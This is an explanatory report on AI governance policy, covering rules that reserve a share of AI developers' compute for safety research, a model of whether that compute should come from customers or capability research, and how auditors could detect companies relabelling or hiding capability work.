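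Ending a cap is also risky, because a developer may by then have far more chips to move back to capability research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines an international plan in which total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, an explosion after the deal broke down that year would be 25 times as fast. Much less compute would accumulate under a one-year cap. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) adds that if a rule delays only large training runs, researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, and progress may jump once training resumes. This is a reason to limit experiments as well.

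### A model with three uses of compute

Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from. The model divides a developer's compute so that

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during a period that begins when AI can do all coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. It rises at the pace

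φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is total compute, φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F, and ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. If ε is 1/2, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 per cent of its original level (the square root of a half). The whole period then takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because total compute keeps growing, so the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

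The risk of permanently losing human control over AI rises with capability, and knowledge from safety research reduces that risk from then on. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting safety share of 5 per cent needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something by watching the models it already sells. Doubling the share to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

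In this scenario, the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, with compute initially split 50 per cent to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. The 75 per cent figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate of the real risk. The results show what would follow if these assumptions were right.

### Who should give up the chips

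Moving chips from customers to safety work reduces service immediately but doesn't delay new models, whereas moving them from capability research delays better models but leaves service unchanged for now. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's main case, a point of safety compute taken from research reduces risk by 25 per cent more than a point taken from customers.

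The comparison then depends on whether customers can use the capability research chips once that research no longer needs them at the end of the period. If they can, finishing a month late deprives customers of a lot of service, but the loss is much smaller if the chips suit only training.

| Source of one more point of safety compute | Service lost | Risk reduction per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|
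| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use its chips afterwards | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Gan finds that customers and research are equally good sources of compute for safety if customers would get 63.5 per cent of compute after the period ends. If customers would get more than that, they are the better source. If they would get less, research should contribute too.

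This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, the compute for safety should come from its share regardless of how much customers can use later, because losing a percentage point causes less delay when the share is large. If capability research starts with less than 42 per cent, the compute should come from customers' share, even if they can't use the freed chips.

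At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at the company should come from capability research. This is plausible but not certain, because research alone may have taken less than 64 per cent of the spending.

### Why safety spending should come early

Gan compares several ways to expand safety research by using chips that would otherwise serve customers. Each reduces the service customers would have received during the 18 months by 11.5 per cent.

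| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (no extra cost to customers) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% once capability is 30% of the way | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Early spending does better because what researchers learn at the start reduces danger for the rest of the period. It also takes less service away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then, and each percentage point of compute provides less service. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent instead of 75, the last pattern lowers it to about 14 per cent.

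In Gan's model, learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the number of chips, an assumption that strengthens this result. Total compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, but researchers learn no more from 5 per cent of it at the end than at the beginning. If they learned more from more chips, waiting would look better, though knowledge gained early would still have more time to reduce the danger.

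Managers at an AI developer have the most reason to postpone safety research during a shortage, when customers are waiting. By the time chips become plentiful, there may be little time left for that research.

### What a shortage does to the choice

A shortage raises the cost of taking chips from customers, but it affects capability research less directly. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips wants to move 5,000 of them to safety research for six months. Customers pay $3 per chip-hour, so taking the chips from them would cost about $66 million in sales.

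If the developer takes the chips from capability research, that team's share falls from 50 to 45 per cent, and its pace falls by about 5 per cent if ε is 1/2. A model that would have taken six months arrives about ten days late. If the model would have brought in an extra $5 million a day, the delay costs $49 million, so capability research is the cheaper source during a shortage. In normal times, when a chip-hour earns $1.20, taking the chips from customers is cheaper, at $26 million. The two sources cost the same when a chip-hour earns about $2.25.

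Gan's model has a similar effect, in which each chip is worth more to customers the fewer they have left. Once customers have given up about 30 per cent of their service, taking chips from capability research loses less value than taking more from customers, even if customers could later use all the research chips.

Managers tend to do the opposite if they protect capability research to stay ahead of rivals. They may put the loss from a ten-day delay at far more than $49 million if it lets a competitor launch first. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce their fear of falling behind.

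### Research under a false label

Leicht writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure but seem "fairly easy to game". A company could describe a capability experiment as a reliability test, or pay another company to run it. It could also have customers' software produce data and then train on it.

The random sample in Dean and Larsen's plan would catch large amounts of relabelling. Suppose a tenth of the compute a company reports as other research is really capability research. If each project's chance of selection is proportional to its compute, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth is mislabelled, the chance falls to 45 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise the false label from the company's own short description.

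The AI Futures Project would discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety work instead of trying to detect it. Developers would have to publish the code and results from their safety compute, so a company that used it for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. The group would start by requiring developers to reserve at least about 5 per cent of their compute for safety, a share low enough that little would go wrong if companies used it all for capability research.

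Lifland divides an auditor's job into checking that the visible chips do what the company claims and checking that the company has no hidden chips. The first check may be hard at Anthropic, which says in its prospectus that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload" (quoted in Gan). An auditor could do the second by comparing the logs with chip purchases, leases and electricity bills.

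The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with the same access as employees could enforce such rules within the United States. A treaty between rival governments would need stronger proof. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the 2026 survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for such proof aren't ready to use.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord under which independent auditors assess their controls on AI models. But according to Gan, the accord doesn't specify an amount of compute for safety.

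### Safety research that raises capability

Under Dean and Larsen's plan, research that makes a model both safer and more capable counts towards the cap. This closes a loophole but may discourage useful experiments. Under a 15 per cent cap, a team that wanted to teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer would have to compete for chips with the team training the next model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting rules should avoid penalising companies for reducing risk.

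The opposite choice weakens the cap on capability research, because safety work can also advance capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that a 25 per cent share of compute for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent spent on capability research. If the official capability share is also 5 per cent, the effective share is 10 per cent. With ε at 1/2, progress would then be 41 per cent faster than at 5 per cent.

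Gan tested fixed shares against 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't raise capability, choosing the shares in advance added at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with choosing them with full knowledge. Where it does raise capability, the gap was as large as 5.9 points in Gan's main case, because the regulator in the model had required too little safety research. Safety research that improves models also brings customers better service sooner, so the regulator could have required more of it at the same cost.

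### Chips without researchers

A company can give its safety team all the compute it promised and still weaken safety research by moving researchers to other work. Suppose the team has 100 researchers and 5,000 chips, and managers move 40 of the researchers to urgent work for customers. The published share of compute for safety doesn't change, and the other 60 researchers can keep every chip busy by running longer versions of old experiments.

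If the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress also holds for safety research, the team would work at roughly 76 per cent of its earlier pace with 60 per cent of the people and the same compute. It would need 87 per cent more chips to make up the difference. AI agents could replace some of the missing people, but someone would still have to decide which questions to study.

Expanding safety research too quickly could also lower its quality. In Gan's model, doubling the share of compute reserved for safety from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by 21 per cent. If a rush to use the new chips made all safety research 17 per cent less productive, the extra compute would bring no gain. A company could report how many people work on safety and how many it moved to other work. These figures would show the transfers but not the quality of the research.

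### What disclosure gives away

Publishing safety research could expose trade secrets, because researchers often work on the company's newest models. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies withhold code that reveals how a model is built, while giving auditors the full records. But the more a company has to publish, the more its researchers will avoid working on its real systems, and their results may then apply less well to the models customers use.

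Rivals could learn something even from the shares of compute that a company reports. If capability research jumped from 50 to 65 per cent in two weeks, they might guess that a large training run had begun. To avoid this, the company could give its auditor current figures and publish them a few months later.

Giving auditors access to a developer's systems increases the number of insiders who could steal from it. Auditors would also be unable to read some conversations, because companies promise certain business customers not to store them. A developer could disguise research as customer use by running it through an account with that promise, so auditors would need another way to tell what the account was for.

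### Three rules in one shortage

Suppose a developer starts with 100,000 chips. A rule could reserve 5 per cent of its compute for safety research, reserve a fixed 5,000 chips, or put approved safety experiments at the front of the queue for up to 8,000 chips. Suppose demand for compute then jumps, an accident closes a data centre, and later a large new one opens.

| Period | Total chips | Chips that researchers request | Fixed share | Fixed amount | Priority |
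|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 100,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Demand jumps | 100,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| A data centre closes | 80,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| A new one opens | 200,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |

A fixed share and a fixed amount protect the same number of chips when only demand changes, but not when supply changes. The fixed amount protects more chips after the accident, but it makes up only 2.5 per cent of compute once the new data centre opens. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had the same weakness.

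The priority rule gives researchers the most during the shortage, when they need 7,000 chips. The extra 2,000 chips cost $144,000 a day in lost sales if each chip-hour earns $3. In normal times the rule wastes no chips, because researchers take only what they ask for. But someone has to approve the experiments, and managers could press that person to approve fewer. The company could also move half the researchers to other work and still follow the rule, even though requests might fall from 7,000 chips to 3,500.

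A combination would probably work better. The developer could reserve 5 per cent of its compute or 5,000 chips, whichever is more, and use the priority rule for tests that can't wait. This would guarantee researchers 5,000 chips after the accident and 10,000 once the new data centre opened. When researchers didn't need all their chips, the developer could lend the spare ones to customers for a week at a time.

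The rule also needs a short accounting period. Suppose the company must give safety 5 per cent of its compute over a whole year, and it has 100,000 chips in the first half and 200,000 in the second. It could give safety researchers nothing for six months and 15,000 chips for the next six, and still comply. A two-week minimum would prevent that, but it would also forbid a one-month delay that did little harm. A quarterly minimum would allow the short delay but stop the company from postponing everything until the shortage ended.
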